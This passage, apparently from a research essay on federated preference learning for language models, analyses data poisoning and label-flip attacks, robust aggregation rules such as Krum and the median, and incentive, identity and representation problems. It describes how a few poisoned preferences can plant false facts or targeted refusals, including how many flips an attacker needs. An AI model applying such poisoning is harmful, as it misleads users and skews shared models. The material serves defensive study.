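Evidence about preference learning comes from pooled data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one ordinary user, with no access beyond prompts and upvotes or downvotes, could change a model for everyone, including by adding false facts, invented financial news and insecure code. They also tested how much preference training could change a model's beliefs if the attacker could edit the training data directly. With 10% of 2,000 examples poisoned, the model chose the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

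One user would rarely supply a tenth of a large company's feedback, but one dishonest hospital in a federation of ten would supply that share without special effort. However, Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the success of poisoning depends more on the number of bad examples than on their share.

None of these experiments attacked federated preference learning, so their percentages may not apply to it. The experiments still count against Jiang and colleagues' claim that distributed systems degrade gracefully because a malicious party can influence only its own contribution. That contribution can affect every party because the server averages it into a model they all use.

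### Limiting the influence of extreme updates

Most defences replace the plain average with a rule that gives extreme updates less influence. Four are common:

- **Norm clipping** shrinks any update that is longer than a set limit. With a limit of 2.5, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (1.5, 2).
- **The coordinate-wise median** takes the middle value of each parameter separately.
- **The trimmed mean** drops the highest and lowest few values of each parameter and averages the rest.
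- **Krum** picks the one update that lies closest to its neighbours. Multi-Krum picks several such updates and averages them.

Suppose ten parties report a change to one parameter. Six honest parties report +2, three honest dissenters report −3, and an attacker reports −30. Krum takes the expected number of attackers as an input. If that number is one, Krum scores each party by adding up the squared distances to its seven nearest neighbours (ten parties, minus the one attacker, minus two). A party at +2 has five neighbours at distance 0 and two at distance 5, so its score is 50. A dissenter scores 125 and the attacker 6,283. Krum picks the report with the lowest score, so the result is +2.

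The honest parties' average is +0.33. The table compares this with each rule's result when the attacker reports −30 and when it copies the dissenters and reports −3.

| Rule | Attacker reports −30 | Attacker reports −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −2.7 | 0 |
| Mean after clipping at 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, one value dropped at each end | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Trimmed mean, three values dropped at each end | +0.75 | +0.75 |
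| Median | +2 | +2 |
| Krum | +2 | +2 |
| Multi-Krum, nine updates kept | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Under every rule except the plain mean, the attacker gains nothing by exaggerating. The median and Krum also remove all of the dissenters' influence, returning +2 whether the three dissenters report −3, report −1 or do not take part.

Clipping is much better for the dissenters. It leaves their reports unchanged and limits the attacker to the same influence as one of them. With a limit of 3 and ten parties, one attacker can move the average by at most 0.6, by changing its report from +3 to −3. A lower limit would reduce the attacker's influence further, but if set too low it would also shrink the updates of honest parties with unusual data.

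When a model has many parameters, taking the median of each one can discard knowledge that no party disputes. If three clinics each train the model on a different disease, and each disease affects a different parameter, their updates might be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median for every parameter is 0, so the shared model learns nothing from any of them.

The median also loses much of its protection when honest parties are closely divided. If five honest parties report +2 and four report −3, the median is +2. If two attackers then report −3, six of the eleven reports are −3, so the median becomes −3. The mean moves only from −0.22 to −0.73. The usual argument for the median depends on honest parties roughly agreeing, but in preference learning they often disagree.

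### When dissent and attack look the same

Once the attacker reports −3, the server has six reports of +2 and four of −3. The honest average is 0 if all four parties at −3 are honest, +0.33 if one of them is an attacker, and +2 if all four are. A combining rule that uses only these numbers has to return the same result in each case, so it will be wrong by at least 1 either when all four are honest or when all four are attackers.

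Outside knowledge can reduce this problem, although a better formula for combining the updates cannot remove it. If the operator knows that at most one party is malicious, the honest average is either 0 or about +0.33 (as long as the attacker is one of the four), and a result halfway between them is wrong by less than 0.2. Limiting who can join may therefore help more than improving the formula.

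Jiang and colleagues give the example of a community that sincerely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. Both might prefer answers that cast doubt on a doctor's advice, so their preference pairs can be identical. But the community's distrust may come from a history of bad treatment that the shared model should account for, while the attacker may just want to sell a fake cure.

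The experiments on defences hardly address this problem. In one test, Ye and colleagues used six honest parties with three kinds of data and four malicious ones with two kinds. Krum gave two of the honest parties no weight, even though the test was designed so that honest parties differed in their data but not in their values. Jiang and colleagues propose a benchmark in which about 10% of the parties are malicious and only the results for honest parties count. It would also need an honest minority and a separate score for how well each defence preserves that minority's influence.

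Personal models reduce the conflict but can increase an attacker's influence within a group. One attacker among 40 parties contributes 2.5% of an equal-weight average. If it is one of five parties in a group that trains its own model, it contributes 20% of that group's average.

### Three proposed ways out

Jiang and colleagues suggest three ways to separate attackers from dissenters: trusted parties, checks on safe prompts, and a limit on how far honest parties may differ. They tested none of them and acknowledge that the first two cannot solve the underlying problem.

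#### Trusted parties

The server could choose a few parties that it trusts and reject updates that differ too much from theirs, but the outcome depends heavily on which parties it chooses. If it trusts two of the parties at +2 and rejects every update that points the other way, it removes all three dissenters along with the attacker.

Choosing one trusted party from each side can be even worse. The average of +2 and −3 is −0.5, so a server that accepts only updates in the same direction as this average would reject the six-party majority and keep the attacker. Accepting any update that is close to at least one trusted party's in both direction and size would be safer. All nine honest parties would then pass. An attacker who reports −3 would also pass, but would have no more influence than an honest dissenter.

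#### Agreed safe prompts

The server could also test each party's model on prompts whose right answer nobody disputes, such as a request for help with a violent crime. This might catch attackers like those in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, but the pass mark would be difficult to set because a strict one could exclude honest parties. With one of the experiment's honest datasets, even the model trained without attackers gave safe answers to only 43% of harmful requests.

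A list of safe prompts offers little protection against targeted refusals. In tests by Al Mamun and colleagues, the poisoned models still refused harmful requests, but they also refused ordinary questions about one group. The server could better check for this by asking the finished model the same medical question on behalf of patients from different ethnic groups and comparing how often it refuses. This works without agreement on the right answer, as long as people agree that ethnicity should not affect whether the model answers. But the operator has to think of the group in advance. Al Mamun and colleagues also made a tool for screening job applicants discriminate against graduates of one university, which nobody is likely to test for.

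Parties disagree about some prompts that look safe. An addiction clinic may prefer answers that explain how to take a drug with less risk, while other parties consider the same answers harmful. If the list of agreed answers includes the majority's refusal, the clinic fails the test because of its medical judgement.

#### A limit on honest disagreement

The third proposal assumes that honest parties' preferences lie within a certain distance of a common centre, and treats any party outside that distance as malicious. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which for a choice between X and Y is the difference between two parties' shares of preferences for X.

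When a question sharply divides people, a limit on distance from the centre excludes either the minority or almost nobody. Suppose the centre is the pooled share of 54.4%. Group A, at 90%, is about 36 points away, and group B, at 1%, is about 53 points away. A limit of 40 points would keep group A and exclude group B as an attacker. A limit wide enough to keep group B would also admit every party with a share for X between 1% and 100%.

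A limit could work better on questions where honest parties differ little, such as whether a summary should invent facts. The operator would first have to identify those questions, and a party that disagrees with the list may be the one the limit would exclude.

#### Who decides what counts as agreed

By default, the server operator chooses the trusted parties, the prompts and the limit. Jiang and colleagues list as open questions who should control the server, how to audit contributions and how to provide redress to harmed communities. Hospitals could settle these questions in the same contract as the combining rule, before anyone knows whose updates will look suspicious. The contract should entitle a rejected party to an explanation and an appeal.

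Auditing where the preferences came from avoids some of these disputes. An auditor could visit a hospital and confirm that real clinicians compared the answers, without judging which answers they preferred. This is slow and expensive, but it lets the auditor check whether the preferences are genuine, which is what separates a dissenter from an attacker. A statistical test on the updates can only identify which parties are unusual.

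### How many labels an attacker has to flip

Researchers have proved more about false labels than about false updates, because a label has only two possible values. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (May 2026), Yang, Xu and Lai proved a lower bound on the number of labels an attacker must flip to make DPO learn a chosen target model. They studied pooled data and a simple policy, a softmax over fixed features.

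In that setting, each flipped label shifts the gradient of the DPO loss by a fixed amount, which depends on how different the two answers are but not on what the model has learned so far. To hold the model at the attacker's target, the flips have to cancel the gradient from the honest labels there. The minimum number of flips therefore grows in proportion to the size of that gradient.

In the example of groups A and B, suppose the attacker wants the model to predict an even split between X and Y. The honest labels contain 544 votes for X and an even split requires 500, so the attacker has to flip 44. To make the model predict 1% for X, as a model trained on group B alone would, the attacker has to flip 534.

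The limit gives good protection on questions that many people have answered and very little on those that few have answered. If only 20 people compared answers X and Y, and 11 of them preferred X, changing two of those 11 votes would give Y a majority. Al Mamun and colleagues found a similar pattern in instruction tuning. Poisoning 2% of the data led one model to refuse 68% of questions about whole subjects. When the attack covered only the Democratic Party's health policy, poisoning 0.2% of the data made the same model refuse 73% of questions about it.

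The theorem by Yang and colleagues gives only a minimum number of label flips. Flipping that many may not be enough, and for some targets no set of flips works.

### Training DPO to withstand flipped labels

In October 2026, the same three researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai, used the fixed shift to build a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They score each preference pair by how much a flip would move the gradient. The score is β times the distance between the two answers' features. Their method, Trim-K, drops the K highest-scoring pairs and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps every pair but gives the high-scoring ones less weight.

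The score does not depend on which answer is labelled as better, so the method does not single out people with unusual opinions, whereas Krum and the median can. It may still discard valuable data, because the pairs whose answers differ most are often the most informative about what people want. The operator also has to supply K. If K is too low, more flipped labels remain than the guarantee allows for, and if there was no attack, the method discards good pairs with no benefit.

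The guarantee holds for every possible set of up to K flips, but it does not prove that trimming helps. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, K is 50, the 50 highest scores are all 0.15, and every other score is at most 0.05. With ordinary DPO, 50 flips can move the average gradient by at most 50 × 0.15 / 1,000 = 0.0075. After trimming, the remaining flips can move it by at most 50 × 0.05 / 950, or about 0.0026, but according to the paper's general formula, dropping the 50 pairs can also move it by up to 0.010. The total limit with trimming is therefore about 0.0126, which is larger than the limit for ordinary DPO. Under the same formula, the limit with trimming is larger for any set of scores.

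Trimming can still do better in practice if the dropped pairs resemble the others, because dropping them then does little harm. Yang and colleagues state that their bounds do not rank the methods. In their experiments on three preference datasets, trimming helped most when the attacker concentrated on the high-scoring pairs.

In a federated system, each party would have to trim its own pairs because the server never sees them, and a malicious party could skip this step. Trim-K is therefore better suited to protecting an honest hospital from one dishonest annotator than to protecting the server from a dishonest hospital.

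### Corruption before and after privacy noise

Randomized response, which flips some labels at random to protect privacy, can make poisoning more effective, depending on whether the attacker acts before or after the labels are flipped. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) compares the two orders for RLHF and DPO.

Take the 1,000 people in groups A and B again, with an epsilon of 1. If nobody cheats, about 52.0% of the noisy reports favour X, and the server corrects for the noise to recover the true share of 54.4%. Now suppose an attacker changes 50 labels (5% of the total) from X to Y.

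- **Before the noise:** The true share for X becomes 49.4%. The noise and the correction cancel on average, so the server also estimates 49.4%. The attacker has moved the result by 5 points.
- **After the noise:** The share of reports for X falls from 52.0% to 47.0%. The server then applies its correction, (0.470 − 0.269) / 0.462, and estimates 43.6%. The attacker has moved the result by almost 11 points.

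The correction magnifies the attacker's changes and random errors by the same factor, (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is about 2.2 at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 20, so changing 5% of the reports would move the estimate by 100 percentage points. At ε = 5, it is about 1.01, and the order hardly matters.

If a person gives a false label to an app that works as intended, the app still adds noise to that label before sending it. A party that controls its own software can skip the noise and send anything, which is the more natural threat in federated learning. Strong local privacy therefore makes it more important to know that parties are running the approved program.

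Zhou and colleagues proved that the same factor appears in their upper limit on the harm to a finished model, provided the preference data cover all the relevant features. They believe, but have not proved, that no method can avoid it. They also tuned GPT-2-large on about 1,700 artificial preferences about financial advice and corrupted 10% of the labels. At an epsilon of 1, the win rate was 69.6% with corruption before the noise and 65.4% with corruption after it, but this gap was smaller than the spread between runs, about 5 points. At an epsilon of 0.5, the win rates were 64.4% and 58.6%, with a spread under 3 points, which is clearer evidence that the order matters.

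*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper with overlapping authors, extends the theory to more general models. The limit on the harm is again higher when corruption follows the noise, but only by a factor of about 1.5 at an epsilon of 1, the square root of the earlier factor. When a trusted server adds the noise after collecting the labels, the harm from privacy and the harm from corruption add up, so central noise has an advantage against poisoning too.

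### Defending against updates the server cannot see

Secure aggregation conflicts with most of these defences because it shows the server only the sum of the updates. Krum measures the distances between individual updates, and finding the median requires sorting their values. In the ten-party example, a server that receives only the total of −27 cannot determine whether one party sent −30 or all ten sent −2.7.

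Clipping is easier to combine with secure aggregation, because each party can clip its own update before encrypting it. But a malicious party can skip the clipping, so the server needs a cryptographic proof that each hidden update is within the limit. These proofs add computation for every party. A sealed processor would avoid the problem, because it can run any of these rules on the individual updates.

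The server could also add up the updates in small groups and compare the group averages. If the ten parties form five pairs, the attacker can spoil only one pair. Suppose two pairs contain only parties at +2, two combine a +2 with a −3, and the last contains a dissenter and the attacker. The pair averages are 2, 2, −0.5, −0.5 and −16.5, and their median is −0.5. The dissenters keep some influence here, but a different pairing could give a median of +2. Pairs also offer little privacy, since either party could work out the other's update from the total. Larger groups give more privacy but leave fewer averages to compare, and a single attacker spoils a larger share of the honest updates.

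Safety training and paired questions avoid the conflict because the server applies them to the finished model. They can reveal or repair some of the damage without exposing anyone's update, but they cannot identify the party that caused it, so that party can try again in the next round.

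## Discouraging exaggeration and duplicate identities

Even a party that doesn't want the shared model to fail may overstate its real preferences to get more of what it wants. Suppose three parties each report a reward gap, which is positive if they prefer answer X to answer Y. Their true gaps are +1, +1 and −1. The average is +0.33, so X wins. If the third party reports −3 instead, the average becomes −0.33 and Y wins. The median is +1 in both cases, so X wins either way if the median is used.

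The third party can exaggerate without sending a false number. If it labels 95 of 100 pairs in favour of Y, instead of the 73 that match its true preferences, its reward model will learn a gap of −3 instead of −1. Someone who inspected the labels could not distinguish this exaggeration from a genuinely strong preference.

*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows that parties can exaggerate their model updates in the same way. In the paper's example, four parties want a shared parameter to be 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the party at 2 cares three times as much as each of the others. Honest updates bring the parameter to 1.25. If the party at 0 triples its updates, the parameter settles at 0.94. That party's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the loss of the party at 2 rises from 3.69 to 5.39. In a related model with many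 parties, every party is worse off when they all exaggerate.

Chakarov and colleagues propose a payment to remove the incentive to exaggerate updates. In each round, a party pays in proportion to the squared length of its update minus the average squared length of the others'. If the updates have lengths 1, 1 and 3, the third party pays 8 units and the others receive 4 each. In experiments on handwriting and text prediction, large enough payments made scaling up updates unprofitable. In preference learning, however, an honest party that the model serves badly would also tend to send large updates, and would then have to pay the parties that the model already serves well.

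### Strategyproof rules and what they cost

A combining rule is strategyproof if no party can get a result it prefers by misreporting, whatever the other parties report. The median is strategyproof when the result lies on a single scale and each party wants it as close as possible to its own position. A party below the median can move the median only by reporting a value above it, which pushes the result further from the party's own position.

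Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that MaxMin-RLHF and the utilitarian method of Zhong and colleagues are not strategyproof, meaning that a party can gain by misreporting its preferences. Suppose answers have two features, detail and plain language. Answer X scores 0.5 on both, while Y scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on plain language. Party 1 cares only about detail and party 2 only about plain language. X has the higher average reward, 0.5 against 0.375. If party 1 pretends to dislike plain language, X's average falls to 0.25 and Y wins, which raises party 1's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF if party 2 values both features equally, because X then appears to give party 1 a low reward.

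One liar can make the utilitarian method's result almost arbitrarily bad. In the proof, though, the liar claims a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. Limiting reward size to near the strength of a typical party's preferences would prevent that particular attack.

Pooling the labels also lets people gain by lying. In the earlier example with three answers, pooled training picks Y, with an average share of 70% against 60% for X, although 600 of the 1,000 people rank X first. If those 600 pretend to prefer the poor answer Z to Y, Y's share drops to 40% and X wins. Limiting the size of rewards would not prevent this, because the 600 lie about the order of the answers, not about how strongly they feel.

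Rules that nobody can game tend to give up some welfare because they cannot rely on the reported strength of preferences. Suppose the third party's gap really is −3. Y would then give the three parties more total reward, but the median still favours X. The reports are +1, +1 and −3 whether the third party is sincere or exaggerating, so a rule that stops an exaggerated −3 from changing the outcome also stops a sincere one.

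The loss can be much larger with many answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof RLHF method with k parties achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. They build on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a non-random, strategyproof voting rule that can select three or more outcomes must always follow the same voter.

Suppose ten parties have ten different favourite answers, each worth 1 to its own party and almost nothing to the others. All ten also like an eleventh answer nearly as much as their favourites. The eleventh answer has an average reward of almost 1, but picking any one party's favourite, even if the party is chosen at random, gives an average of only about 0.1.

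*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a less bleak result for models that make a series of choices between two answers. If rewards are weighted sums of known features, holding a separate vote on each choice is strategyproof, and so is picking a party at random for each choice and following its preference. Both rules count only which answer a party prefers, so a party gains nothing by exaggerating the strength of its preference.

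The random rule can still lose almost all the achievable welfare when a large majority mildly prefers something that seriously hurts a few people. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, where the rule lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare. But some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data were worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

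### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, which means that misreporting can raise a party's reward only by a small amount. It relies on these assumptions:

- Each answer has a known list of d features, φ, and party i's reward for it is the weighted sum θᵢ · φ.
- Each of the k parties labels n pairs that it did not choose, following the Bradley-Terry model. A party misreports by labelling as if it had different weights θᵢ.
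- The language model can raise or lower the average level of each feature independently.

The last assumption is doubtful for text, since longer answers usually contain more detail. The algorithm has five steps:

1. For each party, find the weights that make its labels most probable. These are the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a confidence region of weights that also fit the labels reasonably well. More labels make the region smaller.
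3. Take one set of weights from each region and find the median of every weight across the parties. Doing this for all combinations gives a set of possible medians.
4. For each policy (a way the language model could behave), calculate the average reward under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest result. This focus on the worst case is the "pessimistic" part.

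Suppose there is one feature, and the policy can range from −1 (always Y) to +1 (always X). Three parties have estimated weights of +1, +0.1 and −1, each uncertain by 0.2. The median could be anywhere from −0.1 to +0.3, so favoring either X or Y might do harm, and the algorithm chooses 0. If the middle party labels as if its weight were +1, the possible medians run from 0.8 to 1.2, and the algorithm always chooses X. The middle party's true reward rises from 0 to 0.1. It still benefits from exaggerating, but only because the estimates are uncertain. If the parties could report their exact weights, the method would be fully strategyproof.

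With probability at least 1 − δ, party i gains no more from misreporting than

constant × κᵢ × √[(d + log(k/δ)) / n]

where κᵢ is larger when the party's pairs reveal less about the policies that the model might adopt. Collecting four times as many labels from each party roughly halves the limit.

The paper also bounds the welfare loss. If all parties report truthfully, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

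constant × √[d log(k/δ) / k] + constant × k × κ* × √[(d + log(k/δ)) / n]

where κ* measures how poorly the pairs cover the best policy, using the party with the worst coverage. The same bound holds if parties exaggerate in ways that can never hurt them.

The part of the bound with k in the denominator shrinks as more parties join. The other part grows with k, so the number of labels per party must grow faster than k² for the bound to approach zero. Going from 10 parties to 100 would take about 100 times as many labels from each party, or 1,000 times as many overall, to keep the second part from growing. A few hospitals could each supply many labels, but phone users could not.

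The factor of k is probably too pessimistic. Under the bound, ten parties with identical preferences could do ten times worse than one party alone. But in the one-feature example, if every estimate is within 0.2 of the truth, the median is too, however many parties there are.

The other part of the bound is too optimistic because its proof assumes that the median approaches the average as more parties join. This is true if the parties' weights are spread symmetrically, but it can fail otherwise. With groups A and B, the median gap favours X and the average gap favours Y, so the method chooses X no matter how many parties join in the same proportions. The welfare guarantee therefore fails in a case where the choice between the median and the average matters most.

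Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments. For rules too complex to analyze by proof, developers can search for the lie that most benefits the person telling it and measure that benefit. But An and Du warn that a weak search can miss the best lie and make a rule look safer than it is.

### Near-identical answers

A party that supplies the answers for comparison can change the result without lying about its preferences. Suppose someone adds three near-copies of Y to the example with three answers, and people choose Y over each copy half the time. Y's average share falls from 70% to 58% while X's stays at 60%, so X wins.

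Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward learning has this weakness. To fix it, they weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. They then multiply the loss on each comparison by the weights of both answers.

Suppose the possible answers fill a square with sides of length 1, and the dataset has answers at three corners: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last answer at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The last answer and its copy now share a weight of 0.42. They would have far more influence if each received a full weight.

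Procaccia and colleagues prove that if a new answer is close enough to an existing one, adding it changes the learned rewards by as little as desired. The proof assumes that people give similar answers similar rewards, and that the dataset reflects the population's true preferences for every pair of answers. The result also depends on how the developer measures distance, because two answers about a drug may differ only by the word "not" and have opposite meanings.

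Procaccia and colleagues illustrated the problem with descriptions of Paris. They used a language model to write the descriptions and to simulate people who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Standard training gave romance the highest reward, but adding near-copies moved art to the top. With the weights, adding near-copies hardly changed the rewards. The example was built to show the effect, and it does not indicate how common the problem is.

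The weights are harder to calculate in federated learning, because they depend on all the answers and each party sees only its own. If the server supplies the answers, it can calculate the weights itself. Otherwise, the parties would have to reveal something about their answers.

### Inflated counts and split identities

The weights for near-identical answers don't correct for duplicate parties. If one hospital joins under three names, it gets more votes on the same answers.

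The server's weighting rule determines which kind of cheating pays. Take the three parties with gaps of +1, +1 and −1 again, and give each one 100 preference pairs:

| What the third party does | Average weighted by data size | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Claims to have 300 pairs | −0.20 | +0.33 |
| Splits its pairs among three identities | +0.33 | −0.20 |

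The median stopped the third party from exaggerating, but it does not stop that party from splitting into several identities. With equal weights, the five reports are +1, +1, −1, −1 and −1, so the median becomes −1.

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, tested how overstating the amount of data a party holds affects image recognition. Ten of 100 parties trained in each round, and one party claimed three times its real amount of data. Accuracy on a standard set of photographs fell by 2.6% to 3.8%, depending on the training method.

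The FedDua defence compares the total change in a party's model with its average gradient to estimate how many training steps the party took, and from that how much data it has. This kept accuracy close to what it was with honest counts. But the party supplies the information for the estimate, and if it copies each of its pairs three times, it really does take three times as many steps. The server also needs to see individual updates, which secure aggregation would hide.

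### Identity checks, caps and audits

A cap on the number of pairs that count for each party limits inflated claims. However, with a cap of 100, a hospital with 10,000 real pairs would count no more than a clinic with 100, which gives the hospital a reason to register its departments separately. Caps therefore work only if the operator can also check identities.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) calculates how a cap on votes and an identity check work together on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. Someone who wants to cast 1,000 false votes under a cap of 10 per account needs 100 accounts. If an identity check raises the price of an account from $1 to $5, the total cost rises from $100 to $500. The paper suggests setting the cap around the median user's activity, but that would also restrict the most active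 half of honest users. It adds that people may behave differently once they have to log in. This is a particular concern when the votes are about politics or health.

Common identity checks have other drawbacks. *Personhood credentials* (2024) points out that fees burden people with low incomes, that one person can obtain many email addresses and phone numbers, and that checks of identity documents collect more information than necessary. It proposes a credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. A government could issue one to everyone with a tax number without being able to trace its use. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later paper on how to design such systems, reports that some existing schemes instead scan people's faces or irises. No credential stops someone from paying real people to vote a certain way, and a credential for people does not show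 whether two clinics have the same owner.

An operator that cannot exclude every false identity could require a larger majority for changes. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes a voting system that protects the status quo this way. If 20 of 100 registered voters are fake, requiring more than 60 votes for a change ensures that more than half of the 80 real voters support it. Once a third of the voters are fake, the real voters cannot pass a change on their own, even if they all agree. In preference learning, such a rule would favour the reference model's existing behaviour, which a newly admitted community may want to change.

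The operator could also give more weight to parties with a good record. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proves that adjusting weights by the accuracy of past feedback can give parties an incentive to report honestly. This works best for questions with a correct answer. When people just have different preferences, an honest minority may look inaccurate. Newcomers also have no record on which to base their weight.

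An auditor could check a random sample of the preference pairs behind each hospital's declared count. If a hospital had invented 10% of its pairs, an auditor who could recognize invented pairs would miss the fraud about 12% of the time with a sample of 20. If the hospital had tripled its count with invented pairs, the auditor would almost certainly catch it. But the auditor would see 20 pairs that the hospital had joined the federation to keep private, and a small clinic might not be able to afford the audit.

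## Judging whether a wider range of people is served

A federation can keep out false identities, protect its members' privacy and still produce a model that serves no more people than an ordinary chatbot. Supporters such as Jiang and colleagues make two separate claims, that keeping data local brings in people who would otherwise stay out, and that federated training represents those people better once they take part. To test either claim, an evaluator has to decide what the model should do when people disagree, and whose preferences count as the right answer.

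### Three aims, and whose preferences define success

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works published up to October 2026 and sort them by three aims:

- **Overton pluralism** means covering the range of views that people hold or consider reasonable. Asked whether a city should expand its car-free streets, the model sets out each of the main positions.
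- **Steerable pluralism** means faithfully following a chosen viewpoint. Told to put people with limited mobility first, the model argues from that priority.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a population would. If 50% of residents want more car-free streets, so do 50% of the model's answers.

A model can appear to meet each aim and still fail. Suppose residents hold four views and the model lists five, three of which match. It covers 75% of the residents' views, but only 60% of the views it lists are ones they hold. Listing more views could raise coverage while lowering that share. Steering can also overshoot. If 40% of a group prefers X, and the model gives X 54% by default but 10% when told to answer as that group, its error has grown from 14 points to 30. And if people split 70/20/10 over three answers while the model splits 70/30/0, only a tenth of the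 probability is misplaced, but the model has dropped an opinion held by one person in ten.

The personalized federated methods are designed for steerability. The experiments by Srewa and colleagues come closest to matching a distribution. None of the federated experiments measured coverage. Ordinary RLHF with a small β makes it harder to match a distribution because it exaggerates majority preferences.

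The choice of reference group matters just as much. A model that matches the pooled share for X is exactly right about groups A and B together, but far off for each. In a starker example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equally large groups prefer an answer 80% and 20% of the time, and the model predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second, which still matches the overall rate of 50%.

Only 29 of the 70 works specified both an aim and a real group of people to measure it against. None of them tested whether a model covers the views that a particular country or subgroup considers reasonable, although Wu and Bodhwani caution that this count depends on their search rules. Smaller groups are also harder to measure, because the standard error on an evenly split question is about 2.5 percentage points with 400 people and 10 with 25.

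### Whether people join because their data stay put

Jiang and colleagues argue that today's preference data are narrow because a central project has to recruit, check and pay its annotators, which pushes it towards a few countries and a few online job platforms. They expect local training to bring in more communities, but they cite no evidence that those communities would join.

The closest evidence comes from surveys about other kinds of data. In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) asked 698 people to imagine that a non-profit wanted their medical records for research. Some read about a system that randomly alters the records before sending them. Others read about one that stores the exact records and alters only the published results. The odds of agreeing to share were 1.46 times as high for the first system (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2). If half the people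 offered the second system agreed, about 59% of those offered the first would agree.

However, people who read about the first system also made about one more mistake on five questions about who could see their data. Each time, they believed that someone could see records the system protected. A federation may therefore have trouble convincing people that it protects their data.

Payment may matter more than privacy when people decide whether to share their data. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 795 European job seekers about sharing personal data to help check hiring software for bias. On a 0 to 100 scale of acceptability, participants rated anonymization and encryption 76.2, or 86.5 if the system also split the data so that no single organization could read them. They rated no payment 40 and a $5 gift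 card 80. When participants ranked the features directly, they put privacy protection first and payment near the bottom, but when they chose between complete offers, payment influenced them most.

Non-white participants rated the basic protection higher than white participants did, at 80 against 74. If weak privacy were the main thing keeping minorities out, one would expect the opposite. But both surveys recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, so they missed people who avoid such studies, whom a federation would most need to persuade.

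People's willingness to share data also depends on who asks for it. In *Health data sharing in Germany*, 57% of respondents were willing to share health data for research with health insurers and 43% with public research institutions, while 66% were unwilling to share it with technology companies. A federation run by a technology company could conceivably attract fewer people than a pooled project run by a university.

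None of these surveys asked about preferences between a chatbot's answers, and none offered federated learning, in which people send model updates rather than altered or encrypted data. I think local storage makes people somewhat more willing to take part, but the size of the effect for preference data is unknown. The interviews by Kuo and colleagues suggest that institutions may be harder to persuade.

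### What federated training adds once people take part

Even if more communities join, federated averaging does not by itself serve them better than pooling their data would, because FedDPO minimizes the same weighted loss as training on the pooled pairs. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that averaging conflicting updates can produce a model that suits no party well. They recommend personal adapters, mixtures of models or steerable models instead, but a developer could also train all of these on pooled data.

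The same is true of any combining rule. A party computes its message from its own data and whatever the server sent it, so a developer who held all the parties' data, and knew which party each pair came from, could compute the same messages on one machine and combine them with the same formula. Researchers have run their experiments on federated preference learning this way, simulating the parties with data they already held. *APPA* criticizes MaxMin-RLHF for needing central access to every group's data, but this also means that rules favouring the worst-served group do not need a federation. Local storage could still change what people say, for instance if they are franker when their labels stay on their phones, but the experiments did not measure this.

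Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, shows what a developer can do with pooled comparisons that record who made them. The method learns a few basic reward functions and a set of weights on them for each annotator. If there are two functions and an answer scores 2 and 1 on them, the personal reward model of an annotator with weights of 1 and −0.5 scores it 1.5. To answer a user, a language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The operator can replace the voting rule without retraining anything. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, under which adding a near-copy of an answer does not change the outcome. The annotators were simulated, so the demonstration shows that an explicit vote is feasible but not that real people would like the results.

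#### When a party hides its own minority

Federation can make representation worse, because the server can distinguish the parties but not the people within them. In *APPA*, for example, each party is a whole country or demographic group.

Suppose each of ten hospitals has 60 staff from group A and 40 from group B, and about 54% of the staff at each hospital prefer X. If each hospital trains one reward model on its staff's labels, all ten report roughly the same preference for X. The mean, the median and the worst-off rule then all choose X, and a fairness index that compares the hospitals is close to 1, even though nearly everyone in group B dislikes that answer.

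A developer with pooled labels and a record of group membership could spot this immediately. The hospitals could fix it by sending a separate message for each group of staff, but privacy noise distorts results most for small groups, and someone would have to know in advance which groups to separate.

### The strongest pooled comparison

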